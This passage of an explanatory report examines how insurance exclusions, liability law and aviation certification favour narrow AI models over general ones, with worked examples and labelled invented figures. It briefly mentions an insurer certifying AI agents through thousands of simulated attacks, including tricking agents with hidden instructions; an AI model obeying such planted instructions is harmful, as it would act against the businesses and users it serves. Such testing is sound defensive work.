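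Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. That system is narrow, so narrow systems carry this risk too. LumineticsCore could have the same problem. If clinics ran 100,000 tests a year, we would expect about 15 claims costing $3 million, based on the invented figures above. If a faulty update cut sensitivity to 50% and nobody noticed for a year, there would be about 60 claims costing $12 million, all with the same cause.

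A narrow model at least limits a failure to one kind of harm, whereas a fault in a widely used general model could affect hospitals, law firms and shops in the same week. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* lists the potential for large-scale harm, the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses among insurers' reasons for retreating from AI cover.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for US insurers. In January 2026, it made optional exclusions for generative AI available for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury to a customer or damage to someone's property. There are three versions (Carrier Management, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another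 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies for harm caused by a company's products or finished work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that can cover a loose connection. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

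### Whether narrow models escape the exclusions

The ISO forms look like a clear advantage for narrow models, since a model that only flags scans cannot defame anyone or copy a novel. Joseph Lam, who helped write the forms, told Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, that businesses had used AI for decades but several insurers thought generative AI presented unique risks.

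The definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is worded less clearly than intended. It covers a machine-learning model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", and an insurer could argue that "refer this patient" is a response. The word "ability" also creates a problem for narrow products built on foundation models, because the underlying model might be able to write text even if the product never does.

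Other insurers have written their own definitions. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of pension or benefit plans. It applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. Gale thinks even a statistical model might qualify. Hamilton excludes systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. The table gives a plausible reading of each definition, though a court might disagree.

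| Exclusion | General chatbot | Eye test such as LumineticsCore | Statistical model such as a GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Caught | Probably escapes, but "responses" leaves room for argument | Probably escapes, for the same reason |
| Hamilton | Caught | Probably escapes, because it takes photographs and not prompts | Escapes |
| Berkley | Caught | Caught | Possibly caught |

Narrow models therefore get better treatment under some clauses but not others. A product that combines narrow and general models could lose the advantage altogether. If the language model in UpDoc's insulin app recorded the wrong blood sugar and the patient took too much insulin, her injury would probably count as arising out of generative AI, even though the dose calculator is not generative.

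The exclusions also affect some regulated decisions less than their breadth suggests. A missed diagnosis normally leads to a claim on malpractice insurance, and a refused borrower has usually suffered no bodily injury or property damage. Gale notes that exclusions limited to generative AI would not necessarily apply to discrimination by biased lending or hiring software. Under such an exclusion, a lender keeps its existing cover for a narrow scoring model, but Berkley's wording could remove it.

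Policyholders can contest AI exclusions. Policyholder Pulse explains that courts generally read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and may reject a reading that would leave the policyholder with almost no cover. If a lawsuit mixes claims that the policy excludes with others that it might cover, the insurer often has to defend the whole case. As of July, there was no leading case on how courts would interpret the AI clauses.

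### How many insurers use them

Insurers have filed the exclusions widely. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Only Minnesota had none. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, so these figures overstate the number of insurers. They also don't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion, although the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, suggests they do. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

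Seven insurers account for more than 60% of the filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. It also reports that insurers often file a form to have the option of using it, then apply it only to some customers. In an interview with the trade publication Claims Journal, republished by Carrier Management, Lam said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions.

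Insurers face commercial pressure not to use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Claims Journal for the same article that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers might charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

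### What specialist insurers sell

A few companies sell cover for AI errors while others are removing it. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered it since 2018. Its policy pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold or if the model produces discriminatory outputs. The accuracy test suits narrow models because measuring accuracy requires someone to be able to determine the right answers.

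Armilla AI (2026) covers up to $25 million per organisation, including losses from a chatbot's false statements and an AI agent's wrong decisions. Every policy comes with an assessment of the customer's system. AIUC, a San Francisco firm, certifies AI agents before insuring them. Its first public customer was ElevenLabs, whose technology runs more than three million voice agents for customer support. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including attempts to trick the agent with hidden instructions. An insurer can therefore cover an open-ended product if it accepts a large sample of tests instead of exhaustive testing. The FDA has proposed a similar approach for generative medical devices.

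Testudo, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London market, prices its policies using data on AI lawsuits. Before its launch, it promised customers no invasive audits, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A customer with an easily audited model would gain little from that approach. Testudo also planned not to insure companies that develop generative AI or adapt it for sale.

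In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the adviser Joerg Proeve calls total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". He thinks insurers still can't use test scores to set prices. A chatbot's rate of false statements changes with the questions, the version and the business that uses it, and no one has publicly shown how that rate relates to the number and size of claims. Armilla and AIUC also evaluate the systems they insure, so their evaluations are not independent.

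A narrow model removes one unknown for an insurer, the error rate, but leaves the cost of an error unknown. The eye test's error rate is well measured, but the cost of a missed case was an invented figure, and an insurer would need a history of claims to replace it.

Insurers could still favour models that outsiders can check. The Big "I" article on filing trends reports a forecast that insurers will divide their exclusions into blanket ones and ones that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use". The second kind would give a business a direct financial reason to choose an auditable system. But it might not favour narrow models much if a certificate like AIUC's counted as an audit.

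### Developers or doctors

The groups representing hospitals and doctors that want developers to answer for generative devices, as Vaidya reported in October 2026, took their case to the FDA. The FDA can demand evidence from a developer, but it is mostly state courts that decide who compensates an injured patient. (Some safety proposals would go further than the hospitals and make developers of general AI liable even without proof of fault.)

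The groups' argument that developers can best evaluate the tools is persuasive when the clinician cannot realistically check the output, as with LumineticsCore, whose maker has accepted the point. It is less persuasive when a doctor asks a general chatbot to read a scan, because the developer may never have offered the model for that purpose, and the doctor chose the question, the image and whether to believe the answer. A written statement of intended use makes it much easier to see who took which risk.

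A narrow tool can make a doctor's legal position worse. Suppose triage software flags a scan, the radiologist sees nothing, and the patient turns out to have had a bleed. The hospital's records will show that the software was right and the radiologist overruled it, which would impress a jury. The radiologist may have had good reason to doubt the flag, since software that checks for many conditions, such as Aidoc's, can raise many false ones. A doctor who fears such a lawsuit might order extra tests after every flag, or prefer a hospital without the software. A doctor who privately asks a chatbot, by contrast, may leave no trace of the question in the patient's record.

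Doctors also have to consider the risk of not using AI. In a malpractice case, a court generally asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. That standard changes as medicine does. Once most colleagues rely on a tool, a doctor who ignores it may have to justify that choice.

The standard of care could eventually favour general models. Doctors already use chat assistants heavily, whereas many cleared devices may be used in only a few hospitals. A court might ask why a doctor with a baffling patient never consulted an assistant that colleagues used daily. But a standard of care applies to a particular task, so widespread use of chatbots to check drug interactions would not make it negligent to read a mammogram without one. For mammograms, the Swedish trial of narrow software provides much better evidence than exists for any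 chatbot.

A narrow model would also make proof easier. A patient who sues because a doctor didn't use an AI tool has to show that the tool would have helped. An expert could run the stored scan through a locked narrow model and report whether it flagged anything. A general model might answer differently each time, its answer would depend on how the expert worded the question, and the supplier might have withdrawn the version that was on sale when the patient fell ill.

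Large developers could also offset the advantage of narrow models with indemnities, which are promises to pay a customer's losses from certain claims. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can make a more credible promise than a start-up with one product. A hospital might then reasonably choose the general model even if its errors were harder to predict, since the developer would pay for them. This would depend on the terms, because an indemnity for copyright claims would not cover a clinic that a patient had sued over a wrong dose.

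A developer that promised to cover every medical use would face the same open-ended list of possible losses that worries insurers. The developer would be safer covering a few named uses and requiring the hospital to keep to them. The hospital would then be protected only when it used the general model as a narrow one.

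## Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show in advance that dangerous failures will be extremely rare, whereas courts and insurers mostly deal with an AI error after it has hurt somebody. The aviation standard is hard to meet even with a very narrow neural network, and no regulator is publicly known to have certified one for a safety-critical function in a civil aircraft. The closest case is a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

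### From requirements to code

Developers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. They start with what the aircraft needs and write increasingly detailed requirements until each one can be turned into code. Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An auditor can find the line that compares the height with 500, the line that checks the wheels, and the tests that run both. The auditor can also check for missing code and for code that meets no requirement, which may do something nobody intended.

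A neural network that learned the same job from recorded landings would have thousands of weights instead of such lines, and no weight would stand for "500 feet". The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between levels of requirements as broken, because training produced the network and no engineer designed it.

Engineers also measure how much of a program their tests have run, which exposes forgotten branches of the code. That measure is almost useless for a network, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. (The three work for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.)

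Neural networks are harder to certify for more safety-critical functions. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a design assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for software with no effect on safety. Fewer of the standard's objectives apply at Level D, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that learned software can meet them. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) aims for Level C with networks that read the signs beside runways. It treats the trained networks as the detailed requirements, so that the code can be traced to them. But testing must still provide much of the evidence that the networks do what the aircraft needs.

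### How much testing can prove

For an airliner, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate,

chance of seeing no failures = e^(−rate × hours)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit of one per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing such a test, because rate × hours is about 3. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to complete it. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would arguably restart the count.

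The table repeats the calculation for the other levels, using the usual limits for airliners.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |
| B | Hazardous | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| C | Major | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
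| D | Minor | No fixed number | – | – |
| E | None | None | – | – |

Conventional software couldn't pass the Level A test either. Regulators accept it on evidence that its developers followed a disciplined process from requirement to code, and neural networks lack that evidence. Simulators can produce test hours much faster, but those hours count only as far as the simulation matches the real world.

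A designer can also avoid relying on the network alone. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which makes electric air taxis, told a 2025 conference that learned modules need surrounding hardware and software to detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Such safeguards help with failures that another system can recognise, but much less if a camera system overlooks a glider, because nothing in its output would look wrong.

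### ACAS Xu and the compressed tables

ACAS X is a new family of collision-avoidance systems. ACAS Xa is meant to replace the system that airliners use now, which tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise turns. The designers of ACAS X modelled how two aircraft might move during an encounter, and a computer calculated in advance a score for every possible advisory in every situation. In flight, the system looks up its situation in the resulting tables and issues the advisory with the highest score.

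The tables are too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 GB after a roughly 180-fold reduction, and a system holding it would need at least 4 GB of memory. The latest versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables. A wrong advisory from a network could turn an aircraft towards the other one.

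The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. The program Reluplex treats a network as a set of equations and searches a given region of inputs for any that would break a stated rule. For example, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If a complete search finds no such input, the rule holds for every input in the region. Researchers used Reluplex to check ten such rules on early ACAS Xu networks.

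Verification provides much stronger evidence than a test, but it covers only the rules somebody wrote down. A network could satisfy all ten rules and still disagree with the table in thousands of other situations. The computation required also grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues report that a later comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

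Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built on an earlier proposal to accept that the network will make mistakes and list them all. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Together these have about 38.6 million possible situations, few enough to run every one through the networks and compare the answers with the original table. Wherever a network is wrong, the correct answer goes into a small extra table, the "safety net". In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed.

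The networks were right in 99.65% of situations for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, which leaves roughly 7,500 and 810,000 corrections to store, respectively. The combined systems take up 4.76 MB and 223 MB, and by construction they match the original tables at every listed situation. A less accurate network would require more stored corrections, but the combined system would still match the tables.

The guarantee has limits, several of which Christensen and colleagues point out. It covers only the situations on a grid, but real aircraft also encounter situations between the grid points. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds and at one moment in the encounter. HCAS also fixes both speeds. A full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table, compared with about 54,000 for HCAS.

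The memory saving is less convincing than the guarantee. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems' memory use with the 4 GB needed for the real ACAS X table, which is far more detailed. A plain list of the best advisory in each HCAS situation, at one byte each, would take about 2 MB, less than half the size of the network and safety net together. The method could still save memory on the full tables, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

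Proofs of this kind also require knowing the right answers in advance. For ACAS Xu, the tables supply them, assuming the tables are correct. No table lists every possible camera image of the sky and states whether it contains another aircraft, yet image recognition is one of the main jobs aircraft makers want neural networks to do.

### Learning assurance

EASA handles such cases with learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training, so that the model meets its requirements and works on inputs that weren't in its training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned part, making a W.

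For a network that detects other aircraft, the developer would first define the conditions it must work in, such as daylight, certain weather and a range of distances. The training images would have to cover those conditions and be correctly labelled. The developer would then test the trained network on separate images and estimate how much worse it might perform in service than in the tests. Finally, the developer would freeze the network, move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the move had not changed its behaviour.

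EASA also expects explanations for two audiences. Engineers and auditors need enough detail to find the cause of an error, while a pilot needs an explanation they can use in the time available. If nobody can fully explain the network, the developer has to add other protections.

How much a developer has to show depends partly on the user's role. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. The examples in the table are illustrative.

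| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person | Pointing out another aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | Acts automatically under a person's oversight | Changing course while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A drone avoiding traffic with nobody watching |

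These numbers measure independence, while the letters A to E measure how bad a failure could be. A Level 1 assistant could still do serious harm if it misled a pilot who relied on it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has said it will initially accept machine learning only at Level C or below, and only if the developer trained the model beforehand on labelled examples. It also won't allow a lower standard for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

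### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, helped EASA work out what learning assurance should involve. Their first joint study covered a camera system that guides landings, and their second covered one that detects other aircraft (Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*). The second took ten months and ended in May 2021 with a 136-page report (AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, 2021). EASA used findings from both in its first guidance on machine learning. Daedalean also studied landing guidance with the FAA, and in flight tests that system recognised runways it had not been trained on as well as ones it had (AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*).

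The traffic detector, PilotEye, grew out of work with the US avionics maker Avidyne. It uses a camera on the aircraft to look for possible hazards, including gliders and parachutes that send no radio signal. Its neural networks can detect an object from a few pixels, but they perform worse as visibility falls. Daedalean trains the networks on the ground and then locks them, so the same image always produces the same output. An update must pass new tests before a mechanic installs it.

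Daedalean's PilotEye is a narrow model that has a stated purpose and cannot change in flight, yet it has taken years to assess. Daedalean says that the FAA and EASA opened formal discussions in April 2022 about how to certify it. In August 2025 its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that he was aiming for certification by the end of that year. But PilotEye had passed only two of four audits at about that time, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article by the US pilots' association AOPA. Daedalean appears to have missed the target, as neither it nor the regulators have announced a certificate since.

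Destinus, a European drone maker, completed its purchase of Daedalean in December 2025 for 180 million Swiss francs (ASDNews, 2025). Work on civil aviation is supposed to continue, but a Destinus spokesperson had said that the company was fully focused on unmanned aircraft, "primarily for the defense sector" (Alcock, in *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*). Gouverneur told Scerri that unmanned and non-certified military markets are excellent proving grounds. A company that can sell the same technology in those markets has less reason to wait for a civil certificate, which makes slow approval a bigger problem for regulators who want experience with these systems.

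### What regulators have approved

Collins Aerospace has got further with a much simpler system. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot, who can ignore it. Conventional software could already do this, but it needed a heavy calculation, which a compact neural network replaces. Collins chose the function to try out the approval process at low risk, and the safety assessment put it at Level D.

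Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended use, the training data and process, and test results. After working together for more than a year, they agreed in an approved issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that learned software can be certified under existing processes. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the issue paper establishes what Collins has to show but does not certify a product, and Collins does not appear to have announced a product certificate.

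A second candidate for the first certified neural network is a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected such a system to be among EASA's earliest AI approvals, and in July 2026 EASA approved one for Embraer's E2 jets. It continually compares the runway left with the distance the aircraft needs to stop, using the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability and the state of the runway. Engineers can do that with ordinary physics. Neither Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) nor the available part of the English-language coverage mentions machine learning, so there is no good reason to count the system as a certified neural network.

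ACAS X is harder to classify. The FAA says the system's risk models were "developed through machine learning", and the industry has published standards for the system. But the standard version uses tables calculated in advance from a model that people wrote, and engineers can look up any entry. If that counts as machine learning, aviation accepted machine learning some time ago by putting the results in a form that people can audit. The neural networks that would replace the tables are still at the research stage.

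In radiology, a few hundred stored scans can be enough to measure a triage program's error rate to the FDA's satisfaction, but a Level A aircraft function has to be so reliable that no practical number of tests could measure its failure rate. Aviation rules restrict narrow neural networks as well as general models, and conventional software is still used instead.

### Europe's drafts and the joint standard

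EASA is trying to write general rules before it approves many products. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal responding to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at EASA's Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

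EASA also published a draft of its third concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Concept papers are guidance that shows applicants what the agency is likely to want. This one extends the guidance to Level 3 and to two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. EASA (2026) did not mention language models when it announced the draft. In September it listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference, so its work on them seems to be at an earlier stage.

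A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, is writing the detailed method as a standard with two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. It would do for learned software roughly what DO-178C does for conventional code. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE and EUROCAE team, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change afterwards, and it goes no higher than Level C. It also excludes information security and human factors.

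The committee has existed since 2019. A first ballot on the draft brought about 1,800 comments, and the members have not agreed on how to handle Levels A and B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a publication target of 31 December 2026, moved back from June. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in 2027.

### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. An applicant proposes a product, then works out with the FAA, in an issue paper, what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would be minor, or with drones and experimental aircraft, and move to higher-risk uses as it gains experience. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Learned AI can be approved one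 version at a time, but learning AI would need some way to approve the learning itself, which the FAA still regards as a research problem.

European developers will eventually know the requirements in advance, but they may wait years for them. American developers can start now, but each has to negotiate, and what one company learns may not help the next. The Collins agreement supports the American method, although an altitude adviser is such an easy case that it gives little evidence of how the FAA would treat a network that detects traffic. EASA has meanwhile used special conditions to work on early applications without waiting for its final rules, which narrows the difference between the two approaches.

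The two agencies also want somewhat different evidence. The FAA worries that the joint standard focuses mainly on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. It wants figures for each system, such as its expected error, how much a small input change alters the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A manufacturer might find it too expensive to satisfy both agencies separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the agencies run joint pilot projects and recognize more of each other's findings.

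US manufacturers want regulators to judge the whole system rather than the model inside it. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also argue that AI should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional technology with the same risks. That is fair for the permitted failure rate, but a developer who can't trace a network's behaviour to its requirements needs a different kind of evidence that the network is safe.

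### Where language models fit

A language model would be difficult to certify as part of an aircraft function under any of these schemes. Developers usually train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which the first edition of the joint standard does not cover. They can check whether a set of sky images covers the weather in which a traffic detector will fly, but they have no comparable check for training data drawn from a large part of the internet. Even a fairly small language model, with seven billion weights at one byte each, would need about 13 times the flight computer's 512 MB of memory. Better hardware could solve the memory problem fairly soon.

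Developers are trying less critical uses first. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its September 2026 conference. One finalist analyses aviation safety reports, and another, Xcert AI, helps engineers work through certification requirements. A third, FOR-DEC AI, would help pilots organise information and compare options when something goes wrong. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the software's reasoning. Language models suit all three kinds of work, although the public descriptions don't confirm that every finalist uses one. Researchers have also tried language models as an interface for air traffic controllers keeping aircraft apart.

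The cockpit aid raises the hardest questions. The FAA objects to describing AI as a copilot because the term blurs who is responsible and might lead pilots to expect the AI to fail as a person would. Pilots are more likely to make that mistake with a system that talks fluently than with a warning light. A crew in an emergency would also have little time to check the system's explanations.

For tools used on the ground, EASA proposes to consider whether anyone checks the output. If an engineer independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may not need separate approval. If people rely on the output without such a check, the evidence for the tool should be proportionate to the risk. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft a compliance document and then verify each statement. A model used to select which safety reports an airline's staff read would need more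 scrutiny, because staff might never see an early sign of a faulty part if the model ranked that report too low.

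## What protects narrow models, and how general models get in

General models compete openly for the whole task in only one of the eight cases so far, answering doctors' questions. In the others, a general model may read documents, hold a conversation or be part of a product, but the regulated output still comes from a product with a narrow use, a formula or conventional software.

| Case | Who decides | Which rule binds | Is the narrow option also more accurate or cheaper? | How far general models have come |
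|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging urgent scans | FDA, then the hospital that buys | Clearance for a stated use | Usually more accurate: published results beat the best of four general models on 27 of 35 imaging tasks | A foundation model runs inside a cleared product, and some doctors consult chatbots informally |
| Insulin doses | FDA, then the clinician who sets the rules | Clearance as a dose calculator | Fixed rules are cheap to run and easy to test | A language model apparently handles the conversation but not the dose |
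| Doctors' questions | The doctor or hospital | Usually no device review | Disputed: two studies from June 2026 disagree | They compete for the whole task |
| Credit refusals | The lender | Duty to give specific reasons | A scorecard's reasons are cheaper to produce and check | They can word the notice |
| Predicting default | The bank, under supervision | Non-binding guidance on models | Boosted trees beat language models but narrowly lose to the newest foundation model for tables | No good public evidence that one decides on loans at a US bank |
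| Car insurance prices | The insurer, subject to state review | Filing of rates and rating factors | A GLM is easier to review but probably a little less accurate than boosted trees | They summarise claims and read documents |
| Paying for errors | Makers, insurers and courts | Contracts, policy wording and negligence law | Known error rates make losses easier to estimate | Specialist insurers cover some chat and voice agents |
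| Aircraft functions | FAA and EASA | Proof of safety before use | Conventional software is easier to certify | They help with documents and safety reports on the ground |

Rules and accuracy often favour the same model, which makes it hard to tell which matters more. The best evidence that rules matter comes from car insurance, where insurers use boosted trees to find patterns and then file a simpler formula with regulators. Default prediction gives the best evidence that accuracy matters, because language models are less accurate than boosted trees even in tests where no rule applies. Cost also matters in most of the cases, but the cost of satisfying a regulator matters more than the cost of running the model.

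### What a better general model would change

A narrow model may stay in use because a general model cannot yet meet a rule, because the narrow model does the job better, or because nobody has tried to replace it yet. A more capable general model would weaken some of these protections more than others.

Rules that rely on test results protect narrow models least. The FDA mostly wants evidence that a device works for its stated use, and a general model that reads scans better will produce better evidence. Its maker would still have to name each use and pay for each test, but a rich company can do that. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions doesn't favour narrow models as such. According to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the agency asks whether the output gives a clinician something to act on and whether the clinician can independently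 assess its basis, and it asks this of statistical models, rules engines and generative AI alike. A narrow tool that doesn't show its basis could therefore need device review when a general one that does show it would not.

Aviation rules would keep general models out much longer, because greater capability doesn't make a network's behaviour easier to trace to written requirements, and a larger network may be harder to analyse. Insurance price filings are a similar barrier, since the reviewer wants to see every factor and its number. The duty to explain credit refusals is a less certain barrier. A general model restricted to a fixed list of factors could comply, but one that read bank statements as free text would have trouble complying however capable it became.

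Narrow models' better performance is probably their least durable protection when the inputs are images or text, because general models have improved so fast at both. The advantage should last longer on tabular data. For example, a borrower's income and past payments predict default only imperfectly, so even an ideal model might not score far above boosted trees that use the same columns. A general model that only matched the trees might give the lender no reason to switch, unless it used information that the trees don't receive.

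Running costs could also keep simple models in place after they lose their accuracy advantage. Suppose an insurer produces 100 million quotes a year. A language model that cost one cent per quote would cost $1 million a year to run, while a GLM would cost almost nothing.

Habit is harder to measure, but one hospital product is an example. In 2022 Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a second version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found it better than the first version on every measure at all four US health systems they studied. Yet by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Some may have had good reasons, since switching takes staff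 time and the new version may need tuning to local patients. Such habit slows replacement without preventing it, and it would protect a general model just as well once a hospital had built its routines around one.

### Four ways in

General models can enter regulated industries most easily by handling the paperwork and summaries that surround a decision, where rules are lightest. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's January guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) mentions that Europe's AI Act can exempt a system from its strictest duties if people use it only for preparatory tasks. But preparatory work can still determine the outcome. If a loan officer reads only a language model's summary of a 40-page application, and the summary leaves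 out a recent pay rise, the officer may refuse the loan because of that omission.

A narrow product can also be built on a general model, as Aidoc's scan software is built on a foundation model. The regulator tests the narrow outputs, and the maker avoids training a new model for each product. But several makers may adapt the same foundation model and inherit the same blind spot. Suppose a hospital buys two detectors that each miss 10% of bleeds. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bleeds will get past both. If they share a foundation model and miss the same scans, 10% will. Separate approvals would not reveal this, because each regulator's file covers one product.

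A general model can enter from above by choosing which narrow tools to call and combining their results, much as GPT-4o did with two heart models in HetMedAgent. Evidence about the tools doesn't cover the choice between them. If a general model sends 95% of the relevant scans to a detector that catches 90% of bleeds, the combination catches 85.5%, although the detector's published figure is still 90%. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health record software, wants to make such arrangements easier. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it says it wants room for products that combine a standard format for health data with the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to data and tools.

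In the fourth way in, engineers have a general model write a narrow program, and perhaps help check it, and then run the program alone. A general model could write a dose calculator with fixed rules, for instance, or the code that trains a lender's boosted trees. The regulator would examine an ordinary program that behaves the same way every time. The narrow program would still make the regulated decision, but it would be cheaper to build because the general model had done much of the engineering.

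Checking is the harder part. In Perez and Kloese's 2026 test on insurance filings, four general models found between 10 and 14 of the 30 faults in a sample filing, even after the researchers had rewritten the prompt to cover faults that the models had missed. Newer models would probably find more. Letting one model write both the program and its tests is also risky, because the same misunderstanding could appear in both and every test would pass.

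Formal proof reduces that danger for rules that people can state exactly. For example, a dose calculator might have to follow the rule that a dose may never change by more than 20% in one step. A general model could write the calculator together with a proof that it obeys the rule for every permitted input, and a separate, much simpler program could check the proof. A reviewer would then have to trust the checker and the wording of the rule, but not the model that wrote the code. This wouldn't work for software that looks for bleeds in scans, because nobody can write down exactly what a bleed looks like in every image.

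### When one broad approval is cheaper

Narrow models might also lose their place because approving them one at a time becomes expensive. Suppose that approval of a separate narrow model costs $1 million per function. A broad system costs $8 million for evidence about the shared model, plus $0.3 million for each function. (All these figures are invented.) The broad system is cheaper when

number of functions > shared cost ÷ (cost of a separate approval − cost of adding a function)

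The right-hand side is 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4. With 11 functions, separate models cost $11 million and the broad system costs $11.3 million. The broad system is cheaper with 12 or more. At 12, it costs $11.6 million, compared with $12 million for separate models. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Broad system is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | 12 functions |
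| Two makers split the shared cost, so each pays $4 million | 6 |
| The shared cost doubles to $16 million | 23 |
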